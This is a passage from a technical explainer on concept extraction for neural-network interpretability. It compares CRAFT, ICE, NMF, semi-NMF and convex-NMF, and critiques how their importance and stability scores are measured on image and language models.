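TCAV measures a concept's importance with a derivative, which describes only very small changes. Network gradients are also noisy, especially in layers far from the output. CRAFT makes larger changes. It multiplies each strength by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and runs the rest of the network to get a class score Y. The *total Sobol index* of concept i is

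Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept i's multiplier can change, including variance from interactions with other concepts. Suppose the class score is the product of two multipliers, as if the network needed both concepts. Var(Y) is then 7/144 and each numerator is 4/144, so both indices are 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

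If only a linear layer follows, the concepts do not interact, and each concept's index is its squared contribution to the class score divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. In the earlier example from ICE, the concepts contributed 2 × 2.5 = 5 and 0.5 × −1.5 = −0.75, so their indices are 0.98 and 0.02. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that contributed −6 would have a higher index than one that contributed 5, even though removing the first would raise the class score.

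In their later comparison of extraction methods, Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that ordering concepts by their signed contributions is optimal at this layer for two standard tests of importance. *Deletion* removes the most important concepts first and tracks how quickly the class score falls, while *insertion* starts with no concepts and adds them back. Several simpler measures, including the gradient multiplied by the strength, always give the optimal order. Sobol indices ignore the sign and can fail to give it, so they are more useful at earlier layers, where concepts can interact.

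Sobol indices ranked concepts by importance better than TCAV scores in CRAFT's experiments. Fel, Picard and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 100,000 ImageNet images for each of five random seeds. The class score fell faster during deletion and rose faster during insertion when they ordered the concepts by Sobol index rather than by TCAV score. The result also held when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorisations.

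The CRAFT paper takes the small variation in deletion curves between runs as reassurance that NMF's lack of a unique solution isn't a serious problem. But different dictionaries can produce similar curves, so this is weak evidence that the runs found the same atoms.

### Finding a concept in the image

Because CRAFT averages over the grid, its codes don't show where a concept is. To recover the location, Fel, Picard and colleagues calculate how each strength changes with each pixel. By the chain rule, this requires the derivative of the activations with respect to the pixels, which is routine to compute, and the derivative of the strengths with respect to the activations. The latter is harder because the strengths come from an optimisation algorithm rather than a formula.

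The *pseudo-inverse* of the dictionary does give a formula, but it finds the best strengths without any sign constraint. For the atoms (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and the activation (4, 0, 1), it returns 1.89 and −0.44, while non-negative least squares returns 1.8 and 0. The derivatives of each strength with respect to the three units also differ:

| | First strength | Second strength |
|---|---|---|
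| Pseudo-inverse | 0.44, −0.11, 0.11 | −0.22, 0.56, 0.44 |
| Non-negative least squares | 0.4, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |

With the constraint, the second strength stays at zero when the activation changes slightly. A heatmap computed with the pseudo-inverse could highlight regions for a concept whose strength in the code is zero.

CRAFT gets the correct derivatives from the conditions that any finished solution satisfies. As the section on NMF explained, either a strength is zero or the error is flat as that strength changes. If the activation changes slightly, the solution must change so that these conditions still hold. Collect the conditions into an equation F(s, A) = 0, where s contains the strengths and the rates at which the error changes with them. The implicit function theorem then gives

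∂s/∂A = −(∂F/∂s)⁻¹ ∂F/∂A.

In the example, the second strength stays at zero, so the first is the best fit using one atom, which is (2a₁ + a₃)/5 for an activation (a₁, a₂, a₃). Its derivatives are the 0.4, 0 and 0.2 in the table, and finding them does not require differentiating through every step of the algorithm. Existing methods that use gradients to find important pixels can then produce a separate heatmap for each concept.

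### How useful the explanations were to people

Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. The *utility* score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who never saw explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. Each group for CRAFT and ACE had 22 to 32 participants.

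| Task | ACE | CRAFT without heatmaps | CRAFT | Best method without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Two species of fox | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the best result from methods that only highlight important pixels.

In the husky and wolf task, which tested whether explanations helped people discover a bias in the classifier, CRAFT raised people's accuracy from about 62% to 94%, partly because of its heatmaps. On leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than highlighting pixels. In the fox task, which tested whether explanations helped people understand the classifier's mistakes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right about 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw none. Neither CRAFT nor ACE beat the baseline on this task, so concepts that look clear can still fail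 to help people predict errors.

CRAFT did better than ACE on all three tasks, even without heatmaps. However, ACE differs from CRAFT in how it samples images, extracts concepts and ranks them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from NMF.

None of CRAFT's human tests compares NMF with PCA. Fel, Picard and colleagues varied the factorisation only in an appendix test of importance scores, which had no human participants. The direct human evidence for NMF over PCA therefore still comes from ICE.

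### Grass at the top and bottom of an image

Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise ICE for finding concepts tied to a location. They write that ICE would treat grass at the top of an image as a different concept from grass at the bottom. *FACE* repeats the claim that ICE finds only localised concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues contrast ICE's "localized" concepts with CRAFT's "location invariant" ones.

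The example about grass is wrong. Zhang and colleagues make each position from every image a row of one matrix, and all the rows use the same atoms. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) likewise describes ICE as finding one global set of concept directions for a layer, with scores for each position. If two patches of grass produce the same activation, their rows are identical, and the matrix doesn't show which was at the top.

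Collins and colleagues make the same point about their method, which arranges the activations the same way. The squared error is a sum over rows, so shuffling the rows of A and U together does not change the error or the best dictionary. In their photographs of the gymnast, the atom for legs followed her legs as her pose changed.

The criticism doesn't apply to ICE, because ICE doesn't use one row per image with the activations from different positions in different columns. If it did, a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 units would give 100,352 columns, with separate columns for grass in each position.

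ICE could still separate the two patches if the network produced different activations for them. Grass at the top of a photograph may be further away, next to the sky or close to the image border, and any of these could change its activation. Cropping removes the surroundings but not the effect of distance. ICE's scores can therefore fairly be called "localized", because they have a position, but its concepts cannot.

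### What ICE and CRAFT each give up

Later experiments show that the choice of rows can affect fidelity as much as the choice of factorisation. In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on four classes, using ResNet50 and 32 concepts. Fidelity was 94.3% to 96.8% for ICE with NMF, 96.6% to 98.7% for ICE with PCA, and 97.6% to 98.8% for CRAFT. CRAFT's non-negative atoms did about as well as PCA's orthogonal ones. One possible reason is that CRAFT directly fits average activations, which are all that the class score depends on at this layer. ICE also fits differences between positions, which don't affect the score.

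*FACE* reports more mixed results from three datasets and two networks, with 25 concepts per class. CRAFT's reconstructions preserved the predicted probabilities better than ICE's in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. With one of the networks, CRAFT's reconstructions kept the correct class only 40% of the time on photographs of trains. But removing CRAFT's most important concepts reduced accuracy more than removing ICE's in all six comparisons, so CRAFT's top concepts seem to matter more to the classifier.

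CRAFT's codes don't record where each concept appears in an image, so CRAFT has to recover a map, usually from the kind of gradients that Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise as noisy. ICE's codes already contain a coarse map. CRAFT also takes more computation per row, because it passes each crop through the network separately, while ICE gets 49 rows from one pass of an image through ResNet50.

Averaging before coding also weakens the sign constraint. Suppose an image has two positions, with activations (4, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the atoms are the same two as before. ICE codes the positions as (1.8, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.9, 0.5). CRAFT averages the activations first, to (2, 0.5, 1), and gets the code (0.94, 0.28). The second concept is weaker in CRAFT because its coefficient at the first position would be −0.44 without the constraint, and averaging first lets this negative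 value cancel part of the concept's strength at the second position.

ICE loses the isolation that crops provide, because each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the image. A row for grass may therefore also reflect the dog standing on it. ICE also has to use the last feature map to keep its weights constant, although concepts may be easier to separate at an earlier layer.

CRAFT can use earlier layers, but its Sobol indices don't show whether a concept supports or opposes a class. At the last layer, an analyst can show this by reporting each concept's signed weight, calculated as in ICE, alongside its Sobol index.

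## Reconstruction, sparsity and stability measured side by side

A concept that disappears when someone extracts the dictionary again from new images may reflect the sample more than the network. Fel and colleagues therefore included stability among the five measures in their 2023 comparison of PCA, K-means and NMF. They extracted concepts from the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, for ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. The classifiers are now old, but later papers still cite the results as a reason to prefer NMF.

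### Five measures on three classifiers

- **Relative error** is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the original activations.
- **Sparsity** is the share of strengths that are exactly zero.
- **Instability** is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between matching atoms from different subsets of the images.
- **FID** compares the real activations with the reconstructions as two clouds of points. It is the smallest average distance that the points must move to turn one cloud into the other. The same abbreviation usually stands for a different distance, which researchers use to judge generated images.
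- **The OOD score** (for "out of distribution") measures how far a reconstruction is from the nearest real activation.

FID and the OOD score are easy to confuse with reconstruction error. Suppose a layer has one unit, and two images give activations of 1 and 3. Reconstructing them as 3 and 1 gives an FID of zero, because the set of activations is the same, although both reconstructions are wrong. Reconstructing both as 1 gives an OOD score of zero, because 1 is a real activation, but an FID of 1.

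Each cell gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order:

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
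| FID (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| OOD score (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

The paper's text defines sparsity as the share of nonzero strengths, but the table evidently reports the share of zeros. PCA uses all its atoms for almost every activation, so it would score 1 under the text's definition. The 0.95 for K-means implies about 20 atoms per class, since K-means uses one atom per activation and leaves the rest at zero. On ResNet50, NMF's 0.44 means that a typical activation uses about 11 of the 20 atoms, which is not very sparse.

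Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance. It reconstructs almost as well as PCA, missing about 32% of the activations' squared length on ResNet50, compared with about 29% for PCA. But FID and the OOD score separate the methods less clearly than the paper's discussion suggests. PCA has the best FID on ResNet50 and ties with NMF on MobileNetV2, while K-means and NMF have the same OOD score on two of the three networks. Apart from sparsity, the largest difference between NMF and PCA is in stability, so the case for NMF over PCA depends heavily on whether the stability score is fair.

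### Matching one dictionary to another

Dictionaries list their atoms in no particular order, so the third atom from one extraction may correspond to the eleventh from another. The stability score has to find the corresponding pairs first:

1. Divide the images of a class into subsets, or folds, of 1,000 images, and extract a dictionary from each fold.
2. For two dictionaries, compute the cosine between every atom of the first and every atom of the second.
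3. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine.
4. Average the cosine distance over the matched pairs.

With 20 atoms there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

Suppose the first dictionary's atom a₁ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the second dictionary's atoms b₁ and b₂, and its atom a₂ has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Pairing the closest atoms first matches a₁ with b₁, which leaves a₂ with b₂ and gives an average cosine of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm instead matches a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for an average of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2.

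A simpler score compares each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. In the example, b₁ is the nearest neighbour of both a₁ and a₂, and the distance would be only 0.15. This score can miss a lost concept because two atoms can share the same nearest neighbour.

### What unrelated atoms would score

A distance of 0.14 is hard to interpret without knowing the distance to expect between two unrelated dictionaries. The following baseline is calculated from simple assumptions and does not appear in Fel and colleagues' paper.

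Take two atoms x and y whose entries are independent random numbers from the same distribution. With thousands of units, sums over the entries are close to their expected values, so

cosine(x, y) ≈ (mean entry)² / (mean squared entry).

If positive and negative entries are equally likely, the mean is zero and so is the cosine. If the entries are instead *half-normal*, meaning that they come from a standard bell curve with any minus signs removed, the mean is √(2/π) and the mean square is 1, so the cosine is 2/π, or about 0.64. Two unrelated non-negative atoms of this kind would therefore have a distance of only 0.36. PCA's atoms can have entries of either sign, so its score of 0.38 on ResNet50 should be compared with an unrelated distance of 1, not 0.36.

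Choosing the best matching hardly changes these baselines because, with 2,048 units, the cosines between unrelated atoms vary by only about 0.01 around 0.64 for half-normal atoms and by about 0.02 around zero for signed atoms.

One can correct for the baseline with

corrected agreement = (matched cosine − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is 0 for unrelated atoms and 1 for identical ones. Applied to the 2023 results, it gives:

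| Method and assumed baseline | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 0 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| NMF, 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| NMF, 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

With a baseline of 0.64, NMF's advantage over PCA disappears. The last row assumes that a random half of each atom's entries are zero. This halves the baseline and restores most of the advantage. We therefore can't tell from the published scores how much of NMF's stability comes from finding the same concepts and how much comes from all its atoms lying in the nonnegative part of the space.

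Real baselines could also be higher than 0.64. Gordon and colleagues measured the average absolute cosine between different atoms of the same dictionary, using embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For NMF, the average was 0.77. These atoms are supposed to represent different concepts, yet they would count as fairly similar in a score based on cosines. But CLIP embeddings contain negative numbers, so the team must have altered them before applying NMF, which may have raised the cosines.

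K-means probably has an even higher baseline on activations that follow a ReLU, because each atom is an average of many activations from the same class. Two averages of just ten unrelated half-normal activations each would have a cosine of about 0.95, or a distance of 0.05, which is close to K-means's score in the comparison.

### Signs and starting points

PCA has a further disadvantage if the score treats opposite directions as different, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Suppose two folds give the same 20 components, but ten of them have opposite signs in the second fold. The ten unreversed components match with a cosine of 1. Each reversed component has a cosine of −1 with its true counterpart and 0 with everything else, so the Hungarian algorithm pairs it with a different reversed component, at a cosine of 0. The average distance is then 0.5, even though only the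 signs differ. This is worse than any of PCA's scores in the 2023 table.

Some PCA software avoids most such reversals with a fixed rule, such as making the largest entry positive. Another solution is to match atoms by absolute cosine similarity. Fel and colleagues describe the 2023 score only as a cosine similarity, but *Archetypal SAE* defines stability so that the matching may also reverse the signs of atoms. If signs did lower PCA's score in 2023, the corrected figures above underestimate its stability.

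Using the same starting point can have the opposite effect, making a method look more stable than it is. Two runs of NMF or K-means that start from the same point may reach the same local optimum even if many other optima fit equally well. PCA has no starting point, so its measured stability can't be inflated this way.

Starting dictionaries from the same point can make them appear much more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on activations from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. The average distance between matched atoms was 0.433 when the two dictionaries started at random and 0.068 when they started from the same K-means centres. A stability test should therefore use a different random start for each fold, or at least report results for both shared and separate starts.

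### Fairer tests

One remedy is to estimate the baseline from real atoms without assuming any distribution, for example by pairing the atoms of two dictionaries at random and averaging their cosines. This baseline accounts for zeros in the atoms and for units that are strongly active for every concept. The corrected score then measures how much more similar the matched atoms are than random pairs.

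*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applies a similar correction to a score for how well features match concepts that people have labelled. Even untrained autoencoders score higher as their dictionaries grow, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Stability scores have the same problem, so comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes need a separate baseline for each size.

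Another option is correlation, which subtracts each list's average before computing the cosine, so unrelated half-normal lists have a correlation of about zero. Marvi and colleagues match components by correlating their responses to images rather than the entries of the atoms. They also describe a comparison that needs no matching. For every pair of images, they record how often both images have the same strongest component across 50 runs of Bayesian NMF. Two systems are similar if they group the same images together.

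*Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested whether results depend on how atoms are matched. It compared dictionaries from three random seeds on CLIP activations, matching atoms first by their cosines and then by their average strengths on each of 50,000 images. Both matchings ranked the methods in the same order on all three measures of consistency. A baseline is still needed, however, because average strengths are also non-negative when the codes are.

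None of these scores shows whether a dictionary has found a different subspace or only divided the same one differently. PCA often does the latter, because components with similar variances can rotate freely from one sample to the next. Suppose one fold gives the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another gives (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The matched atoms have a cosine of 0.71 and a distance of 0.29, but both dictionaries span the same plane and give the same reconstructions.

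*Principal angles* measure the difference between the subspaces themselves. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. In the example both cosines are 1, so both angles are zero.

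Principal angles also reduce the unfair advantage of non-negative atoms. For two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 20/2,048, or about 0.01. It rises only to about 0.06 when 20 unrelated half-normal atoms span each subspace. The atoms all point roughly toward the positive corner, but this gives the subspaces only one shared direction out of 20, whereas it raises the similarity of every pair in the atom-by-atom score.

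Reporting scores for both atoms and subspaces would show why a method is unstable. If the atoms differ but the subspaces agree, the constraint has not fixed the axes, and more data may not help unless it separates the variances along them. If the subspaces differ too, the sample may be too small. Principal angles, which compare subspaces, are not useful for overcomplete dictionaries, because these usually span the whole space and the angles are then zero whatever the atoms are.

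### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most later comparisons use networks with negative activations, where ordinary NMF doesn't apply directly. They often use semi-NMF instead, which requires only the codes to be non-negative. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, tested it on the last layer of DINOv2 along with PCA and several sparse autoencoders. Their results include:

| | PCA | Semi-NMF | TopK autoencoder |
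|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 192 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Variance explained | 84.2% | 57.2% | 88.6% |
| Classification accuracy (84.3% originally) | 81.8% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Coherence comparisons won | 53.9% | 78.1% | 47.4% |
| Agreement between runs | 100% | 77.3% | 81.2% |

PCA's perfect agreement is compatible with the 2023 result because the two experiments tested different things. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data, and PCA has no randomness, so it returned the same components each time. Fel and colleagues changed the images. A method can be repeatable on one dataset and still give different atoms on another, so a stability score means little unless one knows what changed between the runs.

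Non-negative codes don't have to reconstruct activations as poorly as Semi-NMF's did. A dictionary containing each of the layer's 768 axes in both directions has 1,536 atoms and can rebuild any activation exactly with non-negative strengths. Semi-NMF had four times as many atoms, so its poor reconstruction must come from the algorithm fitting the data poorly or from a penalty on the codes.

For the coherence comparisons, three vision-language models judged which of two concepts had the more coherent set of images, using the nine images that most strongly activate each concept. Semi-NMF did best of the 12 methods on DINOv2, but on another image network it won only 46.6% of comparisons, against 42.3% for PCA. On DINOv2, PCA also scored higher than Semi-NMF on the CLIP similarity of each concept's top 30 images, 62.8 to 55.9. Together, these results support non-negative codes less strongly than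 the 78.1% does alone.

*Archetypal SAE* reports a much larger stability advantage for semi-NMF. With about 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, its matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.925 across four random seeds, compared with 0.542 for a TopK autoencoder. But the semi-NMF dictionary had a *stable rank* (its total squared length divided by the squared length along its strongest direction) of only 5.4, compared with 141.6 for the autoencoder. This means a single direction accounted for almost a fifth of the semi-NMF dictionary's squared length and less than 1% of the autoencoder's. When so many atoms share a direction, even unrelated ones have a high cosine, so part of the 0.925 probably reflects this baseline similarity. Semi-NMF also explained less of the variance, at 67% against 90%.

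Stability also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary finds the right concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this with 12 sets of artificial images, where each image was a collage of four objects from a known collection. They gave each method as many atoms as there were objects and checked whether the strength of some atom could predict if a given object was present. K-means, the most stable method in 2023, had an average accuracy of 76.8% on DINOv2, below PCA (79.8%), a TopK autoencoder (81.4%) and semi-NMF (83.0%).

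These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with nine objects to choose from and 80% of the time with 20. Only the archetypal autoencoders that the paper introduces, which reached about 95%, were clearly above this range.

Gordon and colleagues tested *Varimax* on CLIP, where it did better than NMF at both reconstruction and sparsity. Varimax rotates principal components within their subspace to concentrate their weights while keeping the atoms orthogonal. Its relative squared error was 0.15, compared with 0.43 for NMF, and its codes scored 0.38 on Hoyer's sparseness index, compared with 0.13. The altered embeddings may have put NMF at a disadvantage, but the result shows that orthogonal atoms don't always produce the densest codes.

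The clearest recent evidence that individual principal components are unstable comes from a comparison with sparse autoencoders rather than NMF. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on five kinds of data, using two text embedding models. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in the autoencoder for another kind of data. For PCA the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Arbitrary signs probably don't explain a figure of 0%, since about half of any matching components would have the same sign by chance. A preference for the positive corner can't explain the difference either, because the autoencoders' atoms can have entries of either sign.

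Peng and colleagues argue that a sparse dictionary recovers the most common features in its data, so dictionaries learned from two datasets share the features common in both. A principal component depends on the covariance of all the data, so a change in how often topics occur can rotate it even if the model represents each topic the same way. Their test counts individual atoms, so the subspaces PCA found may still have overlapped considerably.

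## Activations and concepts that take negative values

ICE and CRAFT take their activations from layers that end in a ReLU, so none of them are negative. But most activations in a transformer can have either sign, and NMF can't reconstruct negative numbers. For example, the closest it can get to −3 is 0, which adds 9 to the squared error no matter how many atoms the dictionary has. If positive and negative activations are equally common and equally large, NMF fails to reconstruct at least half of their total squared length.

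### What shifting and splitting do

One can make the activations non-negative first, by adding a constant to each unit or by giving each unit two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. Both change the angles between activations. The table shows this for two activations that point in opposite directions:

| Treatment | First activation | Second activation | Cosine |
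|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Subtract each unit's minimum | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Add 10 to every entry | (11, 9) | (9, 11) | 0.98 |
| Split into positive and negative parts | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |

Shifting the activations preserves the distances between them, so K-means finds the same clusters. But NMF fits a cone with its tip at zero, and shifting moves the data relative to that tip.

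Splitting preserves each activation's length but does not always preserve sums. Suppose two concepts have directions (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and an image showing both has the activation (1, 2), which is the sum of the two directions. After splitting, the directions become (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the activation becomes (1, 2, 0, 0), which no combination of the split directions can give. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations.

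### Semi-NMF

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, dropped the sign constraint on the atoms and kept it on the codes. *Semi-NMF* looks for the U and V that

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0.

*A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (2015) describes this as soft clustering, where the atoms resemble cluster centres and the code shows how well an activation fits each one.

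The usual algorithm alternates between the two matrices. With U fixed, ordinary least squares gives V = AᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹. With V fixed, the algorithm multiplies each strength by the matching entry of

√( ([AV]₊ + U[VᵀV]₋) / ([AV]₋ + U[VᵀV]₊) ),

where [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, [X]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones, and the division is entry by entry. This factor is never negative, so a strength can't change sign. For the single atom (1, −1) and the activation (2, −1), a strength that starts at 1 rises to 1.22, then 1.36, and settles at 1.5, which is the least-squares answer. For the opposite activation, (−2, 1), the factor is zero, so the strength becomes zero and the atom contributes nothing.

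Like NMF, semi-NMF only adds atoms and never subtracts them, but its atoms can have negative entries that cancel positive entries in other atoms. For example, the atoms (1, 1) and (−1, 1), each at strength 1, add up to (0, 2). Zero activation at a unit therefore no longer means that every atom in use is zero there. The argument that NMF finds parts relied on that property, as did the conditions under which NMF has a unique solution. In the earlier example with concepts at 0 and 60 degrees, NMF had to place its first atom at 0 degrees. Semi-NMF can also place it below 0 degrees, so the range of exact solutions is wider.

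Non-negative codes alone constrain the reconstruction very little. Gillis (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proves that semi-NMF with k atoms can always do at least as well as the best unconstrained factorisation with k − 1. One way to see this is to take any k − 1 atoms and add one more, equal to minus their sum. Adding the same amount to every strength, including that of the extra atom, then leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With two atoms v₁ and v₂, the code (3, −2) becomes (5, 0, 2), because

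5v₁ + 0v₂ + 2(−v₁ − v₂) = 3v₁ − 2v₂.

Semi-NMF with 21 atoms can therefore match the reconstruction of an uncentred SVD with 20, by using the SVD's atoms plus one more. Any claim that semi-NMF finds better concepts must be based on something other than the sign constraint, such as a sparsity penalty or how the algorithm reaches its solution.

Gillis also proves that semi-NMF is NP-hard even with one atom, where NMF is easy, and that sometimes no best solution exists. One example has the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the atoms (1, δ) and (−1, δ) for a small positive δ. Reproducing the third activation exactly requires a strength of 1/(2δ) on both atoms, and the error on the other two activations shrinks towards zero as δ does. At δ = 0.01 the total squared error is only 0.0002, but the third activation uses two nearly opposite atoms that each have a strength of 50 and almost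 cancel. At δ = 0 the atoms can't produce the third activation at all. A penalty on large strengths stops them from growing without limit.

### Convex-NMF

*Convex-NMF* restricts the atoms again, by building them from the data. It adds the constraint

V = AᵀW, where W ≥ 0 and each column of W sums to 1.

Every atom is then a weighted average of real activations, which can have either sign. *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015) notes that this makes the atoms behave more like cluster centres. According to *Tensor Algebra and its Applications to Data Science and Statistics* (2022), the constraints also tend to produce sparse matrices, though they don't require sparsity.

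In the 60-degree example, convex-NMF has only one exact solution. The atoms must lie on the line between the two activations, and their nonnegative combinations can reproduce both activations only if the atoms are the activations themselves. These atoms are the true concepts because each concept appears alone in one sample. For the whole dog photographs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the same constraint rules out the true concepts. Every average of the two has a head strength of 1 and background strengths that add up to 1, so the head alone, (1, 0, 0), can't be an atom.

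### Groups of units in language models

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to activations inside the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer made up of separate units. Each unit has a fixed output vector, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the unit's activation. An atom therefore describes a group of units, and adding up their output vectors with the atom's weights gives the group's contribution to the residual stream.

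The data were 200 sentences that another language model wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. Shafran and colleagues extracted 100 to 400 atoms and, at each training step, kept only the largest 1% of each atom's entries by absolute value (5% for GPT-2). In Llama, this leaves about 143 of 14,336 units per atom. Their method forces the atoms to be sparse but only requires the codes to be non-negative.

The first test was concept detection:

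1. A language model describes what the tokens with the highest strengths for an atom have in common.
2. It writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't.
3. For each sentence, the test records the highest cosine between the atom and any token's activation.
4. The score is the logarithm of the average for the fitting sentences divided by the average for the others.

More than 75% of the atoms scored above zero, which means that they responded more to their supposed concept. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to ratios of about 20, 2.2, 10 and 1.6. Semi-NMF did about as well as published sparse autoencoders with far larger dictionaries, and better than autoencoders with 100 atoms trained on the same 200 sentences.

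The second test was steering. Shafran and colleagues added each atom to the model's activations while it continued the phrase "I think that". A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the concept, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested and often matched or beat the difference in means, which needs labelled examples. But the absolute scores were low. In Llama they ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2.

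These results are promising, but the comparison with autoencoders of the same size isn't very informative. Autoencoders normally train on millions of tokens or more, and Shafran and colleagues report that training was unstable with so few atoms and so little data, even though they trained 252 autoencoders to find good settings. The steering test also tried each atom in both directions and kept the best result, so it can't show that the positive end of an atom is the end that represents the concept.

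Sparse atoms seem to help steering more reliably than detection. Keeping 1% of the entries gave the best steering score in all five Llama layers tested, but keeping 10% gave a better detection score in four of six. Shafran and colleagues nevertheless call 1% optimal for both.

The seven atoms for the days of the week shared a core group of units, and each also had units of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared units raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units specific to Sunday raised Sunday's score by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other six days. Orthogonal atoms would probably have obscured this pattern, because the overlap between the atoms reveals the shared concept.

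### Larger dictionaries on vision models

Barez and colleagues, whose co-authors include Shafran and Geva, conclude that semi-NMF is competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations but that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. For language models this seems right. For vision models, *Archetypal SAE* provides one, with about 2,000 atoms trained on all of ImageNet. Fel and colleagues used gradient descent for both semi-NMF and convex-NMF, with a penalty on the strengths so that about 90% were zero. These are the results for DINOv2:

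| | Semi-NMF | Convex-NMF | TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 67.4% | 55.5% | 89.5% |
| Average cosine between matched atoms from different runs | 0.925 | 0.933 | 0.542 |
| Largest cosine between two atoms of one dictionary | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.728 |
| Stable rank | 5.4 | 6.7 | 141.6 |
| Distance from atoms to real activations | 0.430 | 0.087 | 0.551 |
| Interference between conflicting atoms | 0.005 | 0.002 | 135.7 |

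Convex-NMF's atoms are much closer to real activations, as its constraint would suggest, but its reconstructions are the worst. Its stability is high, but its stable rank is low, like semi-NMF's, so the same caution applies to interpreting that stability.

The last row measures how strongly atoms cancel one another when they are active together. All three methods have non-negative codes, but only the autoencoder has much cancellation, so non-negative codes don't guarantee that concepts combine like parts of a whole.

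On the artificial collages of four objects, convex-NMF identified objects with 76.5% accuracy, close to K-means and below semi-NMF. Building atoms from averages of activations might make it harder to isolate a single object, but this constraint can't be the whole explanation for convex-NMF's low accuracy, because the archetypal autoencoders also build their atoms this way and did far better.

### Can a concept have a negative strength?

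Concepts may have only nonnegative strengths even where activations are negative, because the absence of a concept isn't its opposite. A photograph without fur has a fur strength of zero, and it's unclear what a strength of −2 would mean. Negative strengths would also be unclear for many features that researchers have found in language models, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge or Hebrew script. Another argument for nonnegative strengths is that signed codes let one atom stand for two unrelated things, as with the PCA component that contrasted fur with wheels.

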